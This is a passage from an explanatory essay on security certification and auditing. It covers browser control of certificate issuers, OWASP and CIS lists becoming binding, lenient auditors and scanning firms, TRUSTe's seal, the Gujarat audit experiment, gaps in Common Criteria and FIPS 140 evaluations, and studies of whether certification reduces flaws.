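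CESNET calls the Forum "primarily controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft, and Mozilla". Formally, a new rule needs support from both issuers and browser makers. In 2019 the issuers voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about one year, but in 2020 Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer. Issuers had to comply or sell certificates that didn't work on iPhones.

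Google used the same power on 3 December 2026, when its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave certificate issuers until 15 March 2027 to stop using one common type of key. The change is part of the move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Affected websites have until then to get new certificates, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

When Mozilla removed DigiNotar, a reader complained that it was acting as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's software and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That answer is reasonable for users, but less so for issuers and websites, which cannot choose their visitors' browsers. Google runs both a browser and a certificate issuer, so it can remove its competitors' certificates from its browser. Its published reasons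 for removing Symantec and Entrust describe long records of failure, and other browser makers reached similar decisions, which makes a commercial motive less likely in those cases.

### OWASP and CIS lists

Volunteer documents can also become binding when someone with power over a company refers to them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of software security specialists, first published its Top Ten in 2003. The list describes the most serious kinds of flaw in web applications, such as one that lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into a search box. OWASP has no authority over anyone and calls the list an awareness document.

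The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, cited OWASP's guidelines in its first version in 2004. A shop that wrote its own payment page had to deal with the flaws those guidelines covered or risk trouble with its bank. The US Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against companies with poor data security, said in 2015 guidance for businesses that one retailer could have avoided a breach by testing for well-known flaws like those on OWASP's list. After that, it was hard for a company to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

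The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, maintains a list of security measures, called controls, that volunteers from companies and governments help to write. The first is to keep an inventory of every device on the network. California law already required businesses to take reasonable care of personal data but did not define reasonable care. In a 2016 report on data breaches, the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, wrote that the 20 CIS controls were the minimum and that an organisation without all the relevant ones lacked reasonable security. Her opinion did not bind the courts, but her office decided which companies to sue.

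State legislatures went further. Ohio's 2018 law, which gives businesses a defence after a breach, includes the CIS controls among its recognised frameworks. A 2019 Nevada law requires government agencies that hold personal data to follow the current CIS controls or the matching NIST standards as far as practicable. Because the law refers to the current version, the volunteers who revise the controls can change what the agencies are supposed to do.

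Regulators and legislators like such lists because they are free, short and already familiar to specialists. But a list written to educate programmers may be a poor test. A company that checks its software for the ten listed kinds of flaw can still miss others. OWASP recommends a separate, much more detailed standard for verifying that an application is secure.

### P3P and Do Not Track

Two attempts to protect privacy on the web had well-known sponsors but little force. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. A website would describe its use of personal data in a code that browsers could read. The browser would compare this description with the user's preferences and could block the site's cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors.

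Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, gave P3P some support by blocking certain cookies from sites without an acceptable code. But it could not check whether a code was true, or even reliably recognise an invalid one. Google and Facebook sent text stating that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted their cookies anyway. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked the codes of 33,139 websites and found errors in about a third. Microsoft later dropped the feature, and no regulator made a serious effort to punish false codes.

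From 2011, browsers could send websites a Do Not Track signal to show that the user did not want to be followed across the web, and each website decided whether to obey. Advertising companies earned money from tracking, so they had good reason to ignore it. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in 2012, the industry argued that it no longer expressed the user's choice. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal but allowed them to ignore it. The World Wide Web Consortium stopped work on the specification in 2019.

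Browser makers could not enforce Do Not Track the way they enforced HTTPS. A browser can detect whether a connection is encrypted, but not what a company does with a visitor's data on its own servers. It can block some tracking technology directly, as Safari does, but that doesn't depend on the website obeying a signal.

A later signal, Global Privacy Control, works in almost the same way, but California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat it as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's allegations that it had ignored such requests and had not told customers it was selling their data. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

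## Who pays and who checks the assessors

Most companies that need to prove they meet a security standard, including certificate issuers such as DigiNotar, hire their own auditors. These commercial auditors compete for the business of the companies they examine, unlike the government evaluators who assessed products against the Orange Book.

### How leniency wins business

Suppose a card terminal maker needs a laboratory to evaluate a new model. One laboratory wants the full design documents and expects to take nine months. Another asks fewer questions and expects to take five. Both hold the same accreditation, and the certificate will look the same from either one. Since a delay costs sales, the company picks the faster laboratory, perhaps without any wish to hide a flaw. If this happens often enough, the stricter laboratory has to relax its requirements or leave the business.

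*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes this conflict of interest in FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria. It reports that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business because of their standards. Yearly audits add to the pressure, because an auditor that fails a client may lose next year's contract. Overlooking a problem will probably have no consequences for the auditor unless there is a breach.

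Laboratories also face some pressure to be strict. An accreditation body can withdraw a laboratory's licence, which would hurt it far more than losing one customer. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which this had happened, so laboratories have little reason to fear it. The body that issues the certificates checks laboratories more regularly, by reviewing each report, but its officials can easily miss a test that the laboratory should have run and didn't.

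Publishing the report lets outsiders look for such gaps, if it is detailed enough. A customer that relied on a bad report may be able to sue, but would have to show that the assessor's carelessness contributed to the loss. Reputation is the least dependable restraint. It works well when the people who rely on a certificate also choose the assessor, but when the assessed company chooses, an assessor may win more business by being known as lenient than as rigorous.

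### The terminal and the paperclip

Murdoch and colleagues investigated a case in which most of these restraints were missing. The Ingenico i3300 was a shop terminal on which customers typed their PINs. The Common Criteria profile for such terminals required them to detect or withstand any device added to record PINs. The i3300 had room for one in a compartment at the back. A criminal only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. The criminal could then use this data to copy the card's magnetic stripe and withdraw money from older cash machines. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks on the terminal before the researchers published theirs.

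Advertising for the i3300 terminal said that it had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers couldn't find out which laboratory had done the work or get a copy of the report, although both should be public under the Common Criteria. It later turned out that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body that could issue Common Criteria certificates had taken part.

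APACS, which represented British banks, ran this unofficial scheme. It called the terminals it approved "evaluated" rather than "certified", but most shopkeepers would miss the distinction, and vendors claimed certification anyway. GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the Common Criteria in the UK, appeared uninterested in protecting the name.

The laboratory therefore had no government reviewer to satisfy, and buyers could not avoid it in future because they did not know its name. This doesn't prove that the laboratory was lenient. Because the report was secret, outsiders could not tell whether the laboratory had missed the flaw or had found it and judged it acceptable. A government reviewer might also have missed the flaw.

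The secrecy also hurt bank customers, who had no part in choosing the laboratory. When customers disputed a payment, banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence that the system was sound but frequently withheld the reports, so the customer's expert could not check what the laboratory had tested. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not have complete freedom to choose the laboratory when other people must rely on the certificate.

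### Six scanning firms and one faulty shop

Besides filling in the self-assessment questionnaire, most online shops that take cards must hire a firm to scan their website from outside every three months. The PCI council approves scanning firms that pay a fee and pass a test on a trial website.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested these firms with a fake shop that had 35 built-in security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the card industry's rules required the shop to fix 26 of those 29. The researchers ordered scans from six firms as ordinary customers. After each scan, they fixed only what the firm insisted on and ordered another, until the shop passed.

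| Firm | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Found but allowed to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 0 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 7 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 3 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 4 |

All six firms certified an online shop that still had serious flaws. The strictest firm left seven in place and the most lenient about 25. None noticed that the shop accepted customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, which should have made it fail. Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive service did no better than one that cost a sixth as much, because both used the same scanning technology.

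The missed flaws are weak evidence of leniency, because some are hard to find from outside. The shop's logs show that each firm sent it tens of thousands of requests, so the firms had at least tried, and general-purpose website scanners found few of the flaws they had missed. A firm that finds a flaw and lets it pass is harder to excuse. All six firms saw that the shop's database was open to the internet. Under the council's guidelines, this is an automatic failure, but four of the firms certified the shop anyway, including two that the council had approved.

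Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a scanning firm might make more money by being less strict, since shops get frustrated when they fail. Their test could not show why any particular firm passed the shop, and they could not name the firms because some of the contracts forbid customers to publish test results. Shop owners therefore can't use the study to choose a strict scanner, though any who want an easy pass can try several firms and keep the most lenient.

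The researchers then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. They assumed most of these shops had passed an official scan, because their banks would require it. Some banks may not have checked, so the 86% figure may reflect lax banks as well as lax scanning firms.

The council told the researchers that it kept changing its trial websites so that firms couldn't learn the answers. It also said it routinely warned or removed firms after feedback from their customers. Removal is a stronger penalty than Murdoch and colleagues had seen in product testing. But customers are more likely to complain about a false alarm than about a scan that was too easy.

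### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Leniency also affects who applies for a certificate. An easily obtained seal of approval is most useful to businesses that would otherwise look untrustworthy, so they have the most reason to apply. Economists call this adverse selection. In a classic example from insurance, healthy people are more likely to buy an annuity, which pays an income for life, so the seller ends up with customers who live longer than average.

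In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for the same effect in privacy seals, the logos that websites display to reassure visitors. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. If 90 of 900 honest sites and 30 of 100 dishonest sites buy a seal, a quarter of the sites with seals are dishonest, compared with 8% of those without. Most sites with seals are still honest, but a careful visitor should prefer a site without one.

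TRUSTe ran the best-known seal programme, whose members included Microsoft and eBay. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to check for spyware. In a sample of more than 500,000 sites, Edelman found that 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, more than twice the rate among sites without one.

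One site on TRUSTe's list, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts. Edelman gave it a single email address, which then received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe's rules did not necessarily forbid this, and many of the rules only repeated what the law or the card networks already required. TRUSTe had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

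TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor tended to rate sites too harshly and was no authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had named, including Maxmoolah, were no longer members, and that a third had appeared on its list because of a database error. Edelman's seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board is another reason for caution. But harsh ratings alone would not explain the difference unless SiteAdvisor was harsher on sites with the seal. That could happen if those sites had more forms and downloads to test, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and the difference remained.

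A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its members seemed slightly more trustworthy than other sites. This suggests that the problem was how easily sites could get TRUSTe's seal. In theory, visitors should have learned to ignore TRUSTe's seal. Edelman argues that it survived because some people learn slowly or not at all, and because a programme that starts with reputable members can benefit from their reputation for years.

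The US Federal Trade Commission eventually acted against TRUSTe, but the company's payment was modest. The agency's notice, FTC (2015), describes allegations that TRUSTe skipped promised yearly reviews of its members more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The final order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that the company paid $200,000 and did not admit wrongdoing. That is less than $200 per allegedly skipped review, which may be less than a proper review would have cost.

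### The accusations against Delve

Software companies now often act as intermediaries between the auditor and the client. They sell tools for collecting the evidence a SOC 2 report requires, and some also bring in the auditor. The dispute over Delve, one such company, began when a spreadsheet with links to its customers' confidential audit reports became public. Someone then emailed a few hundred customers about the leak and claimed that the reports were fraudulent.

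An anonymous employee of one of those customers, deepdelver (2026), makes the most detailed accusations in *Delve*, which was online by 19 March. The employee alleges that Delve generated near-identical reports for its clients and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review. Two audit firms allegedly handled almost all of the recent work and signed what Delve gave them. The employee also alleges that Delve gave customers minutes of board meetings that never took place. By the employee's account, Delve denied everything when customers asked and blamed jealous competitors.

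These are one side's allegations, not findings by a court, a regulator or the accounting profession. Similar wording across reports would prove little, because auditors reuse standard text for standard controls. Identical test results for companies with different systems, or conclusions written before the evidence was collected, would be much harder to explain. Professional rules require a SOC 2 auditor to design the tests and reach the conclusions independently, so writing the conclusions in advance would break those rules even if every client were secure.

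Companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers and prospective customers, so few people ever see two from the same auditor side by side. The leak made that comparison possible. Under the Common Criteria, anyone can make the same comparison from public records.

The writer also admits that their own employer adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, because nobody could spare a week to rewrite them. Delve hosted a web page that listed security measures the employer did not have, and the page helped the employer win contracts. Delve had first asked for $15,000 but settled for $6,000, including an ISO 27001 certificate and a security test. If this account is accurate, the customer gained as much from a quick pass as Delve did, and had no reason to complain until the leak.

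Whatever the truth about Delve, this way of selling audits increases the pressure on the auditor, because an auditor who upsets a software company may lose hundreds of clients at once rather than a single fee.

### The Gujarat experiment

None of these cases shows what would happen if somebody else chose and paid the assessor. The best evidence comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory hired and paid. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

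Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the existing system. For the other half, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
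- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system to check how honest the audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

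Factories under the old system paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800. Some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

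About six months after the last audits, average pollution from the factories was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the reduction, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate by a third to a half. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, but many stayed above the limit.

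Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Repeat measurements, for instance, would achieve less if factories could still choose auditors known for leniency.

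Two features of the Gujarat experiment may make its results hard to reproduce in computer security. Engineers could repeat a smoke measurement with the same equipment and compare the numbers, whereas two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company manages its passwords well. The regulator also acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories. More honest security audits would have less effect if nobody penalised the companies that failed them.

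Some security assessments are closer to a smoke measurement because they can be checked against a known answer. A scanning firm can be tested on a website with known flaws, like the one Rahaman and colleagues built. The card networks could have such sites scanned regularly, without warning, and could assign scanning firms to merchants for a fixed fee. They have enough power over merchants and scanning firms to impose this, but SOC 2 has no equivalent body. Honest assessment would probably cost more, as it did in Gujarat, where the new fee of about $900 was nearly double the old price.

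Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator a choice. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that India's national rules of 2025 still let a company hire its own auditor, but forbid auditors to have other ties to the companies they audit. The rules' only provision on fees is that the central government may issue guidelines.

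## What a certificate covers and how long it stays true

An auditor in Gujarat measured the smoke from a working factory, but a security assessor more often tests a product in a laboratory, before the buyer connects it to other equipment, changes its settings and installs updates. The buyer may therefore learn little about the system they end up running, even from an honest and careful assessment.

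### Design, installation and recertification

The Defense Department task force that in 1970 doubted whether anyone could build a secure time-sharing computer also considered how to certify one. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), proposed three kinds of certification:

- Design certification tests whether the safeguards in the hardware and software work, and estimates how likely they are to fail. Ware recommended that the people who designed, built or maintained the system should not do this work.
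- Installation certification checks a particular computer in the place where people will use it. Inspectors confirm that the safeguards are present and working, that the building and cables are secure, and that staff procedures support the technical controls.
- Recertification repeats some of the tests at intervals, to find changes that someone made secretly or that maintenance staff made by accident.

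The task force also wanted someone to examine every change to a certified system, whether from the vendor or the user, before it was installed.

Murdoch and colleagues point out that the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria are all forms of design certification. They add that the task force had in mind a computer that was the responsibility of a single agency. That agency could inspect the design, the building and the staff together. Once vendors were selling the same product to thousands of customers, one design certificate could serve them all. An installation check had to be repeated at every customer's site, and a vendor has little reason to pay for that.

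Company audits such as PCI DSS and SOC 2 examine systems in use, and the card networks also run some installation checks but keep the results private. But Murdoch and colleagues find that checking how a customer operates a certified product is often an afterthought, and much less rigorous than checking the design.

### What evaluations left out

IBM's 4758 was an add-on card that stored a bank's most sensitive encryption keys. It held a FIPS 140 certificate at level 4, the highest. To open it, a thief would have had to get past layers of tamper-detecting mesh, a filling of solid epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

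The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but not the Common Cryptographic Architecture, the IBM software that controlled what users could do with the keys. It was supposed to ensure that no single employee could extract the most important keys. In 2001 a researcher found a flaw in it that exposed the keys without any physical tampering. The certificate was accurate about the hardware, but the bank also relied on the software. Ware's task force had warned against adding uncertified parts to a certified system because it was not sure tests could show that the boundary between them would hold.

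*Assurance and Sustainability* describes insecure applications on certified devices as one of the main ways FIPS 140 fails. Many certified devices run such applications, partly because banking standards require old methods so that new equipment will work with old. The payment industry has responded by relying more on its own PCI standards.

An evaluation can also leave things out by making assumptions about the product's surroundings. Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The laboratory had evaluated it against the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), a set of requirements based on the Orange Book's C2 class. The profile assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and offers protection against accidental or casual attempts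 to break in. It also assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management.

Thirty years after the 1972 panel treated the malicious user as the central problem of computer security, Windows earned an EAL4 certificate on the assumption that its users were cooperative. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, an operating-system researcher, translated this for buyers as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". A higher EAL would only have given buyers more confidence that Windows met the same weak requirements.

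Shapiro also compares an EAL4 evaluation to an audit in which the accountant checks that the paperwork exists but never checks the numbers. The comparison goes too far, because the NSA's profile requires independent testing. Shapiro was developing a competing operating system at the time, but he conceded that the profile was the most complete one available for operating systems and that Linux was no better. Redmond Channel Partner says more mildly that the certificate showed Windows to be "securable" rather than secure. That is fair, but an office computer connected to the internet did not meet the profile's assumptions, however carefully its owner configured it.

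Some assumptions exclude the most obvious risk of using a product. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023) cites a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection.

### One flaw in many products

A smart card usually combines a chip, a cryptographic library and an operating system, often from different companies. Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory that evaluates the card can rely on the chip's existing certificate and check only that the card uses the chip properly. This avoids testing the same chip again for every card, but a flaw that the chip's evaluators missed can end up in every card that uses the chip.

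In 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind, called ROCA, in a library that came with Infineon's security chips. The library generated encryption keys in a way that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens could use to vote online, used the library. The government learned of the problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections.

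An earlier warning had failed to reach the right people. In June an Austrian health-service provider had reported the flaw in a memo that went to all EU members. The memo named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the flaw using the certificates. Starting from the two named products, they could identify the chips inside and then find more than a hundred other certificates linked to those chips. This search missed Estonia's card because it used a different chip with the same faulty library. To find it, they had to know that the library was the problem and search for its version number. Their software eventually linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those.

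In *Chain of trust* (2024), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues mapped the references among all 5,394 products with Common Criteria certificates. About 62% of smart cards and similar chips relied on at least one other certified product, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. The most widely used component was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, and 77 other products depended on it directly or indirectly. Of all smart cards with valid certificates in November 2023, 23% depended on at least one of the ten components most widely used at that time.

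A reference does not prove that a product inherits a flaw, since the product may not use the faulty function. But when the researchers examined 245 references to widely used components by hand, 69% came from products that contained the whole component. These components generally had high assurance levels, though, and the references make it possible to trace a flaw. An operating system may contain far more code from other sources, with no certificates to show where it came from.

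Old certificates are another weakness in these chains. The German and Dutch schemes require a new evaluation if the oldest certificate in a chain is more than 18 months old. About 1% of the Dutch products in the study broke this rule, compared with 23% of the German ones, although some re-evaluations may be missing from the public record. One German network device received a new certificate in June 2023 that referred to a smart card whose certificate had lapsed almost three years earlier.

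### Patching a certified product

Buyers of operating systems, like buyers of encryption modules, have to choose between installing a security patch and keeping a valid certificate. The Windows 2000 certificate, for example, covered only the system with Service Pack 3 and one further patch.

Phones and laptops now receive security patches about once a month, much more often than a laboratory can repeat an evaluation. *Assurance and Sustainability* concludes that neither the Common Criteria nor FIPS 140 can cope with this pace, and that PCI's are the only available standards that can.

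The Common Criteria does have a shortcut. If a change is minor, the vendor can apply for a maintenance update, which extends the certificate without a full evaluation. The vendor explains the effect of the change in an impact analysis report, which is not public. Janovsky and colleagues looked for products in which someone had found a vulnerability between certification and a maintenance update. They studied 25 such updates and found three worrying practices:

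- One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to make sure that users kept it switched off.
- Another issued an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public knowledge before the product was certified.
- Several vendors declared that a flaw lay outside the scope of the certificate and gave their reasons only in the unpublished report.

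The researchers do not say how many of the 25 updates had such problems, and they chose products with known vulnerabilities, so the study cannot show how common these practices are. An out-of-scope ruling may be correct, for example if the flaw is in a function that the certified version does not use. But a customer who uses that function is still exposed to the flaw and cannot check the vendor's reasoning. Janovsky and colleagues also found that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the product. This is sometimes the only option, because some components cannot be updated.

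Treating minor changes more leniently also gives makers a reason to present changes as minor. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes an extreme case from aviation. Boeing wanted larger engines on its 737 but did not want regulators to treat the result as a new aircraft, which would have taken much longer to certify. It kept the old airframe and added software to correct for the engines' effect on the plane's handling. Design errors in the software led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

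### Flaws in the standards themselves

A company with a current certificate could meet every requirement and still be insecure because the standard is wrong. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) checked three American standards line by line for such cases. At least three of the six researchers read each standard. They assumed that an organisation did exactly what the standard required and nothing more, then rated each problem by its likelihood and the damage it could do.

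| Standard | What it protects | Requirements | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | Federal tax information | 309 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | 851 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | The North American power grid | 79 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Of the 148 problems, 28 were rated high or extremely high. Some requirements did direct harm. The tax standard required regular password changes, which encourage staff to write passwords down. It also let technicians restore a backup after a break-in without checking whether the intruder had tampered with it. Other requirements were incomplete. PCI DSS required companies to fix weaknesses found in a simulated attack but set no deadline. The grid standard did not require operators to try patches on a test system, although a faulty patch could cut off power to a hospital.

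Four outside experts who worked with the standards professionally then checked 49 of the problems, including most of the serious ones. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. They confirmed 17 of 20 problems in the tax standard and 18 of 20 in PCI DSS, but only one of nine in the grid standard. The grid expert had helped write that standard and explained that related documents dealt with some of the gaps.

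The risk ratings are also open to dispute. New York City's two experts rejected one of the three problems in the top category, a gap in the rules for background checks, because the city already collected the records that the rules left out. The researchers replied that the standard did not require anyone else to collect them. All four experts had seen auditors use the documents as checklists, which supports the researchers' strict reading, though that reading may seem unfair because the documents were meant as guidance. The study shows that an organization can comply and still have serious weaknesses, but it did not measure how often attackers exploit them.

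Many organisations add protections of their own. New York's security staff, for instance, receive an alert whenever a new device joins the network, which the tax standard does not require. An organisation that does only what its auditor checks lacks such protections. A follow-up study, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), examined efforts like these to fill gaps in compulsory standards.

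Penalties can even discourage extra effort. The grid expert told Stevens and colleagues that power companies could be fined for violations they had found and reported themselves. A company that looked harder for weaknesses could therefore pay more in fines than one that did the minimum.

Standards are also harder to correct than software. The researchers found no clear procedure for reporting a security problem in a standard. They tried to contact the tax agency nine times over three months and got only automatic replies. They had more success with PCI DSS because a member of the council passed on their findings. The next version included their advice on separating card systems from the rest of a company's network.

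### Keeping a certificate current

Ware's task force had already proposed a form of continuous monitoring. A test program would run on the computer as if it were an ordinary user and repeatedly try to break the security controls. If it succeeded, the computer would withhold all information until staff had investigated. FedRAMP 20x relies on a related idea. Its automated checks mostly confirm that settings are correct, while Ware's program would have tested whether the controls stopped an intruder.

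Monitoring from outside needs less cooperation. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for servers with missing patches or signs of a break-in and gives each organisation a score. By 2020, insurers relied on it heavily. The scores stay current and don't depend on what a company says about itself, but they cover only what is visible from the internet and can mislead. For example, some firms became reluctant to sponsor hacking contests for schools because a server they had made vulnerable on purpose could cut their score by more than 10%.

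An expiry date is simpler, but it has to suit how fast the product or its attackers change. Common Criteria certificates normally last five years. Murdoch and colleagues note that by the time a payment terminal's certificate expires, the maker has probably stopped selling that model. They suggest also requiring a new assessment when criminals develop better methods. Website certificates can have much shorter lives because a computer can check control of a domain name in moments, while a laboratory may need months to examine a smart card. Expiry also does nothing about products already in use. Janovsky and colleagues found that after a component's certificate lapsed, at least one product with a valid certificate still depended on it for more than a year on average.

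A third approach is to certify how a maker finds and fixes flaws, so that a patch does not invalidate the certificate. Britain has moved in this direction. Its government had decided by 2017 that the Common Criteria was neither necessary nor sufficient for security, and it stopped issuing those certificates in 2019. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, it now pays more attention to the way companies develop critical equipment than to individual products.

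An assessor may approve a well-written procedure that nobody follows. *Assurance and Sustainability* makes this complaint about ISO 27001, whose auditors have to rely on what companies tell them. A maker's record of past repairs would be better evidence, because outsiders can often check when a flaw became known and when the patch came out. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, already sets a deadline that an assessor could use. It gives makers 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw, and they fix more than 97% of the flaws it reports.

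## Whether certification reduced breaches and vulnerabilities

Certification may not prevent any break-ins, even with a good standard and an honest assessor. Comparing the number of breaches at certified and uncertified firms gives a misleading estimate of its effect if the two groups already differed before certification.

### Careful firms and careless firms

Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms. Half are careful, and 2% of them suffer a breach each year. The other half are careless, and 10% of them do. A new certificate has no effect on anyone's security, but 80% of the careful firms get it, compared with 20% of the careless ones.

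| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Breaches a year | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 (8 breaches) | 100 (10 breaches) | 18 of 500 | 3.6% |
| Not certified | 100 (2 breaches) | 400 (40 breaches) | 42 of 500 | 8.4% |

The certified firms have 57% fewer breaches, even though the certificate did nothing. If all the careful firms and none of the careless ones had certified, the difference would have been 80%. Selection can also make a certificate look worse than it is, as may happen when a seal that is easy to get, like TRUSTe's, attracts untrustworthy businesses.

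Random assignment solves this problem because it spreads careful and careless firms about evenly between the groups. The researchers in Gujarat were able to randomize in their study of pollution audits, but studies of security certificates have had to use weaker methods.

### Assurance levels and known flaws

Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier (2014) pointed out in *A quantitative analysis of common criteria certification practice* that the Common Criteria has no scheme for monitoring its own practice, so outsiders have had to work out how certified products perform.

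Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that compares the name, maker and version of each certified product with the US government's public database of vulnerabilities. They ran it on 5,356 certificates, of which 1,631 were still active. It linked 362 products to 3,114 known flaws. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 89% of the software's matches were correct.

About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified. The most common kinds, such as memory errors and failure to check input, were much the same as in open-source software. Known flaws didn't seem to be the usual reason certificates ended early. Of 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, only two belonged to products with a flaw listed in the database.

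The researchers had no uncertified products for comparison, so they tested whether products that were evaluated more thoroughly had fewer or milder flaws. They used rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same products and ranges from -1 (one is the reverse of the other) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The correlation between a product's assurance level and its number of known flaws was -0.02, which could easily be chance. The correlation between assurance level and the flaws' average severity was -0.28, so flaws in products with higher levels tended to be less serious.

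Some parts of the evaluation correlated slightly more strongly with severity than the overall assurance level did (-0.28). The correlation was -0.29 for independent testing and -0.34 for the assessor's search for vulnerabilities. These are still modest, since the assurance level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking. The -0.28 correlation also leaves out most certified products, because a product with no known flaws has no average severity.

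Janovsky and colleagues excluded smart cards from these calculations because the smart-card industry doesn't report flaws mainly through the public database. The software found only two distinct flaws in all the certified cards. One was ROCA, the weakness in Infineon's key-generating library, and the other affected chips like the one in Google's Titan security key. Since smart cards often have high assurance levels, including them would have made thorough evaluation look better simply because their flaws go unreported in the database.

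The link with severity may have causes other than evaluation. Makers that write better software may also be more willing to pay for a higher level. Products with higher levels may do less, which leaves less to go wrong. Researchers also search some products much harder than others, so a product with few known flaws may just be obscure. The software used to count flaws also included those in parts of a product that the certificate didn't cover.

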